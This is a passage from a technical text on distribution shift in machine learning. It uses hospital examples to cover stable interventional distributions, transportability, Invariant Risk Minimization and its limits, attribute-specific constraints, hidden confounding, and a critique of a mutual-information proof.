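Conditioning on some inputs and ignoring others is a crude way to remove an unstable arrow. Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange stable distributions in a three-level hierarchy, from conditional distributions such as P(Y|Z), through interventional distributions, which use the do operator, to counterfactual distributions. Each level can remove unstable arrows more precisely than the one before it.

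As an example of an interventional distribution, suppose a hospital has a portable scanner, which takes worse images, and doctors tend to use it for patients too ill to move. Let M be the scanner used. Pneumonia (Y) affects both M and the image X, and M also affects X. The rule for choosing a scanner differs between hospitals, so the graph also has the edge E → M. Conditioning on M opens the path E → M ← Y, and so does conditioning on X, because X is a descendant of M. The only stable conditional distribution is P(Y), and predicting from it gives every patient the same risk.

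The engineers can instead ask how likely pneumonia would be if someone had assigned the scanner without regard to the patient's health:

P(Y | X, do(M = m)) ∝ P(Y) P(X | Y, M = m)

Both factors on the right are the same at A and B, and the formula no longer includes the rule for choosing a scanner. Suppose 20 percent of patients have pneumonia, and portable scans show an opacity in 60 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. For a patient with an opacity on a portable scan, the formula gives a pneumonia probability of 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16), or 43 percent. If A uses the portable scanner for 80 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones, the true probability at A is 75 percent, because the choice of scanner is a sign of illness. The interventional predictor omits that information to be stable, but it still uses the X-ray.

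An intervention on a variable deletes every arrow into it, but a counterfactual can delete just one. Suppose Y is now the severity of an infection, which raises a patient's temperature. Doctors give sicker patients more of a fever drug, by rules that differ between hospitals. If each dose lowers the temperature by half a degree, a patient who measures 38 degrees after two doses would have measured 39 without them. This corrected temperature depends on the infection but not on the dosing rule, so it gives a stable prediction. An intervention on the dose would also work here, but the counterfactual is more useful when a variable has one unstable arrow into it and others that carry useful information.

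The higher levels need stronger assumptions. The engineers can always learn a conditional distribution from training data, but an interventional or counterfactual one may not be identifiable, that is, uniquely determined by the data and the graph together. Counterfactuals also require an assumption about the form of the relation, such as half a degree per dose. However, every stable conditional distribution can be rewritten as an interventional one, and every stable interventional distribution as a counterfactual one, so engineers who find no stable set of inputs may still find a stable distribution at a higher level.

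### Transporting the result of an experiment

Arrows that mark differences between populations come from the theory of transportability. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, call a graph with such arrows a selection diagram. They consider a hospital A that has run an experiment and a hospital B where researchers can only observe patients. Before looking at any data, researchers can use the diagram to determine whether they can work out a treatment's effect at B from A's experiment, and which further measurements they would need.

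*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines an effect as transportable if A's experimental and observational data, together with B's observational data, determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram. Researchers can show this by rewriting the effect with the do-calculus, Pearl's algebra for expressions that contain do, until E appears only in terms without do. They can then estimate those terms from B's observational data and the others from A's experiment.

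In the simplest case, the two hospitals' patients differ only in age. Suppose a drug cures 90 percent of young patients and 60 percent of old ones in A's trial, and that 80 percent of A's patients are young but only 40 percent of B's. The cure rate is 84 percent at A and will be 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72 percent at B. This is the same reweighting as under covariate shift, applied to the result of an experiment.

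Now suppose the records show only whether a patient uses a walking stick, not the patient's age. B has more patients with sticks. If that is because B's patients are older, the trial result needs adjusting. But if the ages are the same and B hands out sticks more freely, A's 84 percent applies to B unchanged, and reweighting by stick use would introduce an error. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* includes a diagram of this second kind, where the populations differ only in how a recorded variable depends on an unmeasured age. The records of stick use could be identical in both cases, but E points to age in the first and to stick use in the second.

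*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends the approach to arbitrary selection diagrams and gives a graphical criterion for deciding whether an effect is transportable. Finding a stable P(Y|Z) is a simpler problem of the same kind that involves no experiment.

### From graphs to shift types

With a single input, or with all inputs treated as one variable, the placement of the arrows determines the type of shift.

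| Graph | What changes | What stays fixed | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| E → X → Y | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | Covariate shift |
| E → Y → X | P(Y), and usually P(Y\|X) | P(X\|Y) | Label shift |
| X → Y ← E | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | Concept shift |
| Y → X ← E | P(X\|Y), and usually P(Y\|X) | P(Y) | Concept shift, if P(Y\|X) changes |
| X → Y or Y → X, with arrows from E to both | Both factors | Neither factor | Compound shift |

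The third and fourth rows can both count as concept shift, but they call for different responses. In the third row, hospital B has adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia. In the fourth, it has bought a new scanner, and P(Y|X) changes because X is a collider between E and Y. Recalibrating the scanner would solve the problem in the fourth row but not the one in the third.

A single change can easily cause a compound shift. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device that produces different-looking images and is also more available to some groups of patients, who may be healthier or sicker than average. Introducing the device can therefore change the patient population, the images and the frequency of disease at the same time.

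A graph also lets the engineers separate the inputs, which "covariate shift" treats as a block. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, consider a diagnostic model that depends heavily on one blood test and ask how it would perform if doctors ordered the test less often for the same patients. This means changing P(test ordered | age, history) while keeping the distribution of age and history fixed.

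They then searched a real diagnostic model's evaluation data for the patients on whom it would do worst. When they let the whole distribution of inputs vary, the patients they found differed greatly in age from the original population. Ages stayed the same when they let only the ordering of tests vary, so any loss of accuracy reflected clinical practice and not an older population. Like importance weighting, the method can't cover cases missing from the data, such as intensive care patients when the records come from an emergency department.

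### Causal and anticausal prediction

The direction of the arrow between X and Y affects which shifts are plausible. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, where a model predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, where it predicts a cause from its effect. The paper assumes that the mechanism linking cause to effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause), and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

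An example of causal prediction is using a genetic sequence to predict RNA splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins copies of its genes. The sequences differ between species, but evolution may have left the basic splicing machinery much the same, so a model should face a covariate shift when it moves to a new species. Recognizing handwritten digits is an example of anticausal prediction, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the shape on the page. If 7s become more common, P(Y) changes but the way people write them does not, which is a label shift.

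The same assumption affects semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution. In causal prediction, the unlabelled cases improve the estimate of P(X), but P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so they shouldn't help. They can help in anticausal prediction, for example when ill and healthy patients form two clusters of findings and the unlabelled records show where the gap between them lies. Schölkopf and colleagues supported this hypothesis by reanalysing the results of three earlier studies.

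The independence of mechanisms is only an assumption. A hospital could start admitting older patients and change its diagnostic criteria in the same year. Schölkopf and colleagues also assume that no unobserved confounder affects both X and Y.

People can disagree about the direction of the arrow because they take Y to stand for different things. In handwritten digit recognition, Y could be the digit the writer intended or the digit an annotator saw, just as in radiology it could be the patient's true disease status or the radiologist's verdict. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that most image classification is causal, because a person wrote the label after looking at the picture, but it lists predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray as a likely anticausal problem.

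### Invariant Risk Minimization

The causes and effects in an X-ray are things like lungs, fluid and scanner settings, so nobody can draw a useful causal graph of the pixels themselves. The model has to extract these variables from the image. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, assumes that stable relations underlie the pixels and tries to find them by comparing several training domains.

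The model has two parts. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in domain e, the objective is to choose Φ and w so as to

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training domain.

With squared error or the usual classification loss, the constraint means the average label for given features, E[Y|Φ(X)], is the same in every domain where those features occur. It rules out features that include a scanner's colour cast, for example, because the best way to use them will differ between hospitals.

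Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with the graph X₁ → Y → X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both domains. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, so only X₁ passes the test. P(Y|X₁) isn't strictly stable, because the noise in Y also differs between the domains, but its mean is stable, and IRM requires only a stable mean.

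The exact objective is hard to compute, because checking the constraint means solving a separate optimization problem in every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A slope of zero means the model couldn't reduce its loss in that domain by scaling all its predictions slightly up or down.

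Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label in 80 percent of cases in one training domain, 90 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in the test. ERM relied on colour and scored 87.4 percent in training but 17.1 percent on the test. IRM scored 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent on the test. A model given only grey images scored 73.0 percent on the test, so IRM achieved most of the accuracy possible from shape alone.

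*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this success depended on the example. It reduced the task to two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour. The practical form of IRM stopped working when 10 percent of labels were flipped instead of 25, and the colour disagreed with the label in 20 percent of cases in one training domain and 25 percent in the other. On a test domain with the colours reversed, the loss was 0.18 for the exact IRM objective, 0.28 for ERM, and 0.38 for IRM with a linear classifier, which IRMv1 approximates.

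The practical method can end up using colour because its constraint is a simplified version of the exact one. A predictor in this problem is described by two numbers, its confidence when shape and colour agree and its confidence when they disagree. The exact objective requires the average label to be the same across domains for every value of the features. The practical version only requires that rescaling all the predictions wouldn't lower the loss in any training domain, which gives a single equation per domain. Several predictors can satisfy these equations. One ignores colour and has a confidence of 0.8 in both cases. Another uses colour and has confidences of 0.96 and 0.29, and the method selects it because its training loss is lower. Adding training domains of the same kind doesn't rule it out, because a predictor that satisfies the equation for two strengths of the colour correlation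 satisfies it for all of them.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even with unlimited data from each domain. In the paper's model, some hidden features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others, called environmental features, varies between domains. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more training domains than environmental features. For example, if X-rays from different hospitals vary in 100 such ways, IRM needs data from at least 101 hospitals. With fewer, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's invariance constraint and have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

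Arjovsky and colleagues proved IRM's guarantee only for linear problems. It requires a number of domains that grows with the size of the representation, although two or three were enough in their experiments. For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that some predictors nearly optimize the penalized objective and are almost identical to the invariant predictor on the training domains, yet behave like ERM on domains far from them. If the environmental correlations are reversed in those distant domains, which is the situation IRM was designed for, the accuracy of these predictors falls almost to zero.

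Researchers have continued to work with the idea. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies an IRM perspective to learning features without labels.

### Choosing the constraint from the graph

IRM applies the same constraint to every dataset. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that the right constraint depends on how the misleading parts of the input became related to the label.

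Kaur and colleagues start from a graph in which unrecorded causal features X_c determine the label. X_c and attributes A, such as the angle of an image or the scanner that took it, together produce the input. The attributes do not cause the label. A good model should learn features that behave like X_c, so any independence that holds for X_c should also hold for the model's features. Kaur and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attribute.

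| Kind of attribute | Relation to the label | Example | What should be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Image angle varies between hospitals | Features and A, both overall and within each label |
| Causal | Y → A | Doctors insert a chest drain after the diagnosis, and it shows on later X-rays | Features and A within each label |
| Confounded | A common cause of Y and A | Poor districts have more disease and older scanners | Features and A overall |
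| Selected | Y and A both affect who enters the dataset | The dataset includes only patients who are ill or were scanned on the new machine | Features and A within each label |

These constraints follow from the rules for blocked paths. For a causal attribute, the path X_c → Y → A is a chain, and conditioning on Y blocks it. For a confounded attribute, the path is X_c → Y ← common cause → A. Here Y is a collider, so the path is blocked unless one conditions on Y. The constraint for the chest drain therefore does not hold for the old scanners. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint of this kind is valid for all four, so an algorithm that always uses the same one must fail on some datasets. If the causal features also vary between domains, for example because one hospital treats more women, the constraints hold only within a single domain.

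Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM) requires the user to state what kind each attribute is. It then trains with a penalty on any difference between feature distributions that should match. Experiments compared CACM with ERM and 14 other methods on three sets of images: coloured and rotated digits, photographs of toys under different lighting and from different angles (small NORB), and birds against land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds). In these data, colour, lighting and background are causal attributes, while rotation, viewing angle and weather are independent.

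| Attributes that shift | ERM | Best of the other 14 | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: angle | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys: both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds: background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

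The bird figures are accuracies on the worst-performing group. CACM's advantage is large when causal attributes shift and almost disappears when only an independent attribute shifts. The 50.0 percent for coloured digits is IRM's accuracy, well below the 66.9 percent reported in the original IRM paper. Kaur and colleagues tuned every method with the same random search over training settings.

The comparison somewhat favors CACM, since CACM uses the recorded attributes and the user's knowledge of how they arose. A fairer test of the theory keeps the attributes and changes only the constraint. For toys under different lighting, accuracy was 72.7 percent when the features had to be independent of lighting overall, 79.7 percent when they had to be independent within each type of toy, and 85.4 percent when they had to be independent within each type and domain. Conditioning on domain as well helped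 because the domains contained different toys. On the digits, where every domain drew on the same images, it added less than one point.

These results have several limits. All the methods were tuned on validation data that followed the test distribution, which engineers preparing for an unseen hospital would not have. The main experiments cover only causal and independent attributes. The constraints are necessary but not sufficient, and they can't remove the influence of an unrecorded misleading attribute. The data can show whether an attribute is related to the label, but in the general version of the graph they can't distinguish a causal attribute from a confounded or selected one, so the user has to know which it is. When Kaur and colleagues deliberately swapped the roles of lighting and angle, CACM's accuracy on the toys fell from 69.6 to 65.1 percent, which was about one point above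 ERM.

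## When an unobserved variable affects both inputs and label

In the graph smoking → pneumonia → opacity, the engineers could rely on smoking because nothing else linked it to pneumonia. But poor people may smoke more and also live in damp, crowded housing, which raises their risk of pneumonia whether or not they smoke. If the hospitals don't record who is poor, poverty is an unobserved confounder, U. The covariate shift and label shift assumptions then both fail, and even a direct cause of the label can become an unreliable input.

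The same structure occurs outside medicine. Prashant and colleagues borrow the example of a social services programme that affects children's cognitive ability. A family's socioeconomic status influences both who takes part and how the children do. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that established methods for language models address only the observable part of a shift, and that the unobserved part can distort both evaluation and training.

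### How one hidden change moves every distribution

For a patient with inputs x, averaging over the possible values of U gives

P(Y|x) = Σ_u P(Y|x, u) P(u|x), where P(u|x) = P(x|u) P(u) / P(x).

The factor P(Y|x, u) is the risk for someone whose smoking and poverty status are known. P(u|x) is the chance that a patient with these inputs is poor, and it depends on how common poverty is. Two hospitals can therefore have the same P(Y|X, U) and P(X|U) but different P(Y|X) because one has fewer poor patients.

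The other distributions are averages of the same kind:

P(X) = Σ_u P(X|u) P(u)

P(Y) = Σ_u P(Y|u) P(u)

P(X|Y) = Σ_u P(X|Y, u) P(u|Y)

In each line the first factor stays fixed and the weights change. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of change, called latent shift, in which only P(U) changes and every distribution conditional on U stays fixed. Covariate shift and label shift are special cases. If U affects Y only through X, then P(Y|X, u) is the same for every u, so P(Y|X) stays fixed when the weights change. If U affects X only through Y, then P(X|Y) stays fixed for the same reason. Neither argument works when U affects both X and Y directly.

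This example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The risks are high because the patients' doctors already suspect pneumonia.

| | Poor (U=1) | Not poor (U=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who smoke | 80% | 20% |
| Pneumonia among smokers | 90% | 30% |
| Pneumonia among non-smokers | 70% | 10% |

These percentages hold at both hospitals, but half of A's patients are poor and only a tenth of B's. At A, 40 percent of all patients are poor smokers and 10 percent are other smokers. So 80 percent of smokers are poor, and a smoker's risk is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. At B, 8 percent of all patients are poor smokers and 18 percent are other smokers, so only 31 percent of smokers are poor, and a smoker's risk is about 0.485. The other quantities are calculated the same way.

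| | Hospital A (source) | Hospital B (target) |
|---|---|---|
| P(U=1), poor | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| P(X=1), smokers | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| P(Y=1), with pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.212 |
| P(Y=1\|X=1), ill if smoker | 0.78 | 0.485 |
| P(Y=1\|X=0), ill if non-smoker | 0.22 | 0.116 |
| P(X=1\|Y=1), smoker if ill | 0.78 | 0.594 |
| P(X=1\|Y=0), smoker if not ill | 0.22 | 0.170 |

Every observable row has changed, although the hospitals differ only in the number of poor patients. The engineers also have no stable predictor, because P(Y|X) and P(Y) both differ between the hospitals. Even a model that ignores smoking and gives everyone the same risk has to give a different risk at each hospital. If A and B were the training domains for Invariant Risk Minimization, no choice of features would satisfy its exact constraint.

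Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem. A model trained at A classifies smokers as ill and non-smokers as healthy. That rule is wrong for 22 percent of poor patients and 22 percent of the others, so its error rate is 22 percent at both hospitals. Yet the model gives B's smokers a 78 percent chance of pneumonia when fewer than half of them have it.

### Three prevalence estimates from the same records

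Suppose the engineers have labelled records from A but only the smoking status of B's patients. They see that 26 percent of B's patients smoke and want to know how many have pneumonia.

Under covariate shift, smokers and non-smokers have the same risks of illness as at A, so the estimated prevalence is 0.26 × 0.78 + 0.74 × 0.22 = 0.366. Under label shift, ill and healthy patients smoke at the same rates as at A, so the estimated prevalence is (0.26 − 0.22)/(0.78 − 0.22) = 0.071. The true prevalence is 0.212.

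The covariate shift estimate is too high because it is calculated as if 80 percent of B's smokers were poor. The label shift estimate is too low because it is calculated as if a fall in pneumonia accounted for the whole fall in smoking. Pneumonia would have to almost disappear to lower the share of smokers by 24 points.

The average of the two estimates, 0.219, is very close to the truth only by coincidence. Suppose the hidden variable is frailty, and frail patients smoke less because many have quit on medical advice. Among frail patients 40 percent smoke, against 60 percent of the others. Pneumonia affects 90 percent of frail smokers, 50 percent of frail non-smokers, 50 percent of other smokers and 10 percent of other non-smokers. If frail patients fall from a half to a tenth of the total, the share of smokers rises from 50 to 58 percent. Smokers have more pneumonia than non-smokers at A,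 so the estimated prevalence rises from 50 percent to 53 percent under covariate shift and to 75 percent under label shift. The actual prevalence falls to 37 percent.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the error of each correction. If an engineer keeps A's model because of covariate shift, the error for a patient with inputs x is

p(Y|x) − q(Y|x) = Σ_u P(Y|x, u) [p(u|x) − q(u|x)].

With two groups, the error is the difference in risk between them multiplied by the change in one group's share. For smokers it is (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.80 − 0.31), or about 0.30. More data from A does not reduce it. The paper states that the error is non-zero whenever there is a latent shift, but with three or more groups the terms can cancel. If patients with a given x fall into groups with risks of 20, 50 and 80 percent, and the lowest- and highest-risk groups grow by equal amounts while the middle one shrinks,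 the average risk doesn't change.

Label shift correction fails here even with the correct prevalence. If the engineers knew that B's prevalence was 21.2 percent and used it to adjust A's model by Bayes' rule, smokers would get a risk of 49 percent, which is nearly right, but non-smokers would get 7 percent when their true risk is 12 percent. The adjustment multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, whereas the fall in poverty affects smokers and non-smokers differently.

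The right correction reweights the hidden groups:

q(Y|x) = Σ_u P(Y|x, u) p(u|x) r(u) / Σ_u p(u|x) r(u), where r(u) = q(u)/p(u).

If hospital A had recorded poverty, the engineers could use this formula even though B had not. They would first estimate how many of B's patients are poor, treating poverty as the label in the label shift method. Since 80 percent of poor patients and 20 percent of the others smoke, the share is (0.26 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1. The weights are then 0.2 for poor patients and 1.8 for the others, and a smoker's risk is

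(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 1.8) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8) = 0.485.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that this situation can easily arise when the groups are sensitive demographic categories, which an organisation may collect for training but not have when it uses the model. They also note that moving to another hospital requires only new weights, not a new model. As with the other corrections, A must have some patients from every group found at B. If A has no record of poverty either, the engineers need indirect information about it, such as a patient's address.

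### Why a cause of the label can be an unstable input

The usual argument for relying on causes is *invariance*, the assumption that the distribution of the label given its direct causes is the same in every domain, as long as nothing intervenes on the label itself. *Unsupervised domain adaptation under hidden confounding* (2024) notes that an earlier method for inferring a causal model relied heavily on the absence of hidden confounding. Invariance could hold for smoking and poverty together, but the engineers can only use smoking.

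Hospital C has as many poor patients as A, and smoking and poverty have the same effects on pneumonia at both. But at C, half of the poor patients smoke and so do half of the others, perhaps because of a successful anti-smoking campaign in poor districts and cheap tobacco elsewhere. Only the mechanism that produces X has changed. Without a confounder, this would be a pure covariate shift, and P(Y|X) would be the same as at A.

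But a smoker's risk at C is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, compared with 0.78 at A. At A, smoking is partly a sign of poverty, because 80 percent of smokers are poor and only 20 percent of non-smokers are. The gap in risk between smokers and non-smokers at A is 56 percentage points, of which 20 come from smoking itself and 36 from the difference in poverty. At C, smoking is no longer a sign of poverty, so only the 20 points remain, and a non-smoker's risk is 0.40.

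A causal graph shows why. Researchers often leave a hidden cause out of the drawing and represent it with a bidirected edge, so that X ↔ Y stands for X ← U → Y. Subbaswamy and colleagues use this notation in their work on stable distributions. A bidirected edge has an arrowhead at each end and follows the usual rules for paths. The graph for hospitals A and C has the edges E → X, X → Y and X ↔ Y, which give two paths from E to Y:

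- E → X → Y, which is open unless the model conditions on X;
- E → X ↔ Y, which is blocked unless the model conditions on X, because X is a collider on it.

One of the paths is open whether or not the model uses smoking. So no set of recorded inputs is stable, even though the arrow from E points only to a cause of the label.

The change can't be detected from unlabelled data, because half the patients smoke at both A and C. The prevalence of illness is also 50 percent at both. But the rule that predicts smokers are ill and non-smokers are healthy has an error rate of 40 percent at C, up from 22 percent at A.

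This also limits what engineers can learn by reweighting old records to simulate a change. In an earlier example, the aim was to estimate how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered a blood test less often for patients of the same age and history. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that such a simulation matches a real change of policy only if the variables held fixed account for any confounding between the test order and what it affects. If doctors order the test when a patient looks unwell, and nobody records how the patient looks, then tested patients in the reweighted records are still more likely to have looked unwell. That would not be true if the hospital chose patients for the test by lottery.

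### When an intervention gives a stable distribution

Since the trouble at C comes from what smoking reveals about poverty, one remedy is to ask what a patient's risk would be if someone had set their smoking status without regard to poverty. The answer weights the groups by their shares of all patients, not by their shares among smokers:

P(Y|do(x)) = Σ_u P(Y|x, u) P(u).

For smokers at A, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The formula doesn't depend on how many poor patients smoke, so it gives the same result at C. But it contains P(u), so the result changes at B, where only a tenth of the patients are poor.

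| Risk of pneumonia for a smoker | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from A | None | Fewer poor patients | Smoking unrelated to poverty |
| P(Y=1\|X=1) | 0.78 | 0.485 | 0.60 |
| P(Y=1\|do(X=1)) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| P(Y=1\|X=1, U=1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Hospital C differs from A through the arrow E → X, and intervening on X removes that arrow. At B, the arrow from E points to U, and the path E → U → Y doesn't pass through X, so neither conditioning nor intervening on X blocks it. Subbaswamy and colleagues' condition for a stable conditional distribution likewise requires a stable mechanism for the label and no open unstable paths.

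A bidirected edge can hide this difference because it replaces the node U, so the graph can't show an arrow from E to U. A change in P(U) must instead be drawn as arrows from E to both X and Y, which is a compound shift. The graph then doesn't show that a single hidden change caused both shifts, and reweighting by groups depends on that fact.

In one of Subbaswamy and colleagues' examples, a model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Hospital departments prefer different image styles, which vary in text, orientation and colouring, and the records don't say which department a patient visited. The department links the style to the disease, and the model learns that link, which makes it unreliable in a new department. As with the portable scanner, no set of inputs is stable, but intervening on the style closes the unstable path and still lets the model use the X-ray.

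But the engineers can't use P(Y|do(X)) without knowing it, and A's records of smoking and pneumonia don't determine it. If there were no confounder, the same records would imply that P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.78, not 0.60. In A's data, 39 percent of all patients are smokers with pneumonia. Another 50 percent don't smoke, and anywhere from none to all of them might have pneumonia if they did. Without further assumptions, P(Y=1|do(X=1)) therefore lies between 0.39 and 0.89. Narrower bounds require more information about the data or the confounder. In *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung and Kang (2026) propose a data-driven method for computing bounds on causal effects in this situation, and report that the bounds were valid and tight in simulations and on real data. A randomized experiment at A could estimate P(Y|do(X)) directly, but it would be unethical to assign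 patients to smoke.

The interventional distribution can also be inaccurate at some hospitals, even though it is stable. At a hospital where 20 percent of poor patients and 80 percent of the others smoke, the risk is 42 percent for smokers and 58 percent for non-smokers. The interventional model would still predict 60 and 40, which ranks the two groups in the wrong order. It correctly describes the effect of smoking, but the engineers want to predict who is ill, and at this hospital smoking is mainly a sign that a patient isn't poor.

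Other forms of invariance may do better. In *Boosted Control Functions*, Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) combine machine learning with the simultaneous equations that econometricians use for confounded data. They define a stronger invariance that allows generalization under hidden confounding, even if the data don't identify the function by which the inputs affect the label. Their result applies only to shifts described by a particular class of models, not to arbitrary changes in the confounder.

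### The case for learning domain-specific relations

Reddy and colleagues argue that when the distribution of a hidden confounder changes, invariant relations alone are not enough, so a model should learn how the inputs relate to the label in each domain. They use this to explain why ordinary ERM often matches methods designed for distribution shift, and why adding inputs that don't cause the label can help.

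In the simulation that motivates the idea, the label Y depends on X and on a hidden U whose average differs between domains. Within each domain, Y rises with X, but a regression on the pooled data shows Y falling as X rises. IRM, V-REx (which penalizes differences in loss between domains) and Group DRO (which minimizes the loss in the worst domain) go wrong in a similar way. The regression gives the right direction when its inputs also include summary statistics of X for each domain, such as the mean and quantiles.

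For example, suppose three hospitals have average X values of 0, 2 and 4 and average Y values of 4, 2 and 0, while within each hospital Y rises by 1 for every unit of X. The pooled trend slopes downwards, but the formula Y = X + 4 − 2 × (the hospital's average X) fits all three hospitals. Engineers can use it to predict Y at a fourth hospital once they know the inputs there. The prediction is right only if the average of X differs at the fourth hospital for the same reason as at the other three.

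The theoretical argument uses mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, and it is zero only if the two are independent. I(A; B|C) is the average of the same quantity among cases that share a value of C. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let Φ be the features a model extracts from the inputs and Ŷ its prediction. The aim is to make I(Y; Ŷ), which Reddy and colleagues call predictive information, as large as possible. They write it as

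I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y|E) − ½ I(Φ; E|Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(Φ; E) − ½ I(Y; E|Φ) − I(Φ; Y|Ŷ).

The table gives their name for each term and its value in the smoking example, assuming each patient is equally likely to come from A or B and the model uses smoking without transforming it. The residual is zero if the model gives smokers and non-smokers different predictions.

| Term | Name | Contribution | Value in nats |
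|---|---|---|---|
| I(Φ; Y\|E) | Conditional informativeness | Added | 0.1184 |
| I(Φ; E\|Y) | Variation | Half subtracted | 0.0074 |
| I(Y; E) | Label shift | Half added | 0.0462 |
| I(Φ; E) | Feature shift | Half added | 0.0310 |
| I(Y; E\|Φ) | Concept shift | Half subtracted | 0.0227 |
| I(Φ; Y\|Ŷ) | Residual | Subtracted | 0 |

The total is 0.142 nats, which is also the value of I(X; Y) in the pooled data. The decomposition is correct for any distribution. The prediction depends on the inputs only through Φ, so I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y) − I(Φ; Y|Ŷ). The chain rule for mutual information then gives two expressions for I(Φ; Y):

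I(Φ; Y) = I(Φ; Y|E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E|Φ)

I(Φ; Y) = I(Φ; Y|E) + I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E|Y)

Averaging them produces the decomposition.

Reddy and colleagues use the terms to interpret existing methods. They associate domain-adversarial networks, which train features that don't reveal the domain, with reducing I(Φ; E), and IRM with reducing I(Φ; E|Y). Concept shift, I(Y; E|Φ), is a better match for IRM. If two hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients, the risk at each age is the same, so IRM's constraint holds with age as the feature. But the ill patients at one hospital are older than those at the other, so I(Φ; E|Y) is not zero.

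### A gap in the proof

The argument for domain-specific relations depends on Reddy and colleagues' Proposition 4.2. It states that if U affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, the four middle terms cancel and leave

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y|E) − I(Φ; Y|Ŷ).

For the case X → Y, the proof relies on two inequalities:

I(Φ; E|Y) ≥ I(Φ; E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E|Φ).

The left-hand inequality is supposed to hold because Y is a collider, so conditioning on it opens another path between the features and the domain. The right-hand inequality is supposed to hold because conditioning on the features partly blocks the path between the label and the domain. One inequality gives an upper bound on I(Y; Ŷ) and the other a lower bound. The bounds are equal, which seems to prove the result.

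The smoking example meets the proposition's conditions because poverty affects both smoking and pneumonia, smoking causes pneumonia, and only P(U) differs between the hospitals. But a calculation that is not in the paper, using the values in the table, contradicts the proposition. I(X; E|Y) is about 0.007 nats and I(X; E) is about 0.031 nats, so the left-hand inequality fails. The conclusion also fails, because the proposition gives I(Y; Ŷ) = 0.118, while the correct value is 0.142.

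The two chain rule expressions explain the problem. Rearranging them gives

I(Φ; E|Y) − I(Φ; E) = I(Y; E|Φ) − I(Y; E) = I(Φ; Y|E) − I(Φ; Y).

The left-hand inequality in the proof requires this quantity to be at least zero, and the right-hand one requires it to be at most zero. Both can hold only if it is zero, which is already the proposition's conclusion. The paper reverses both inequalities for the case where Y causes X, but the same problem arises.

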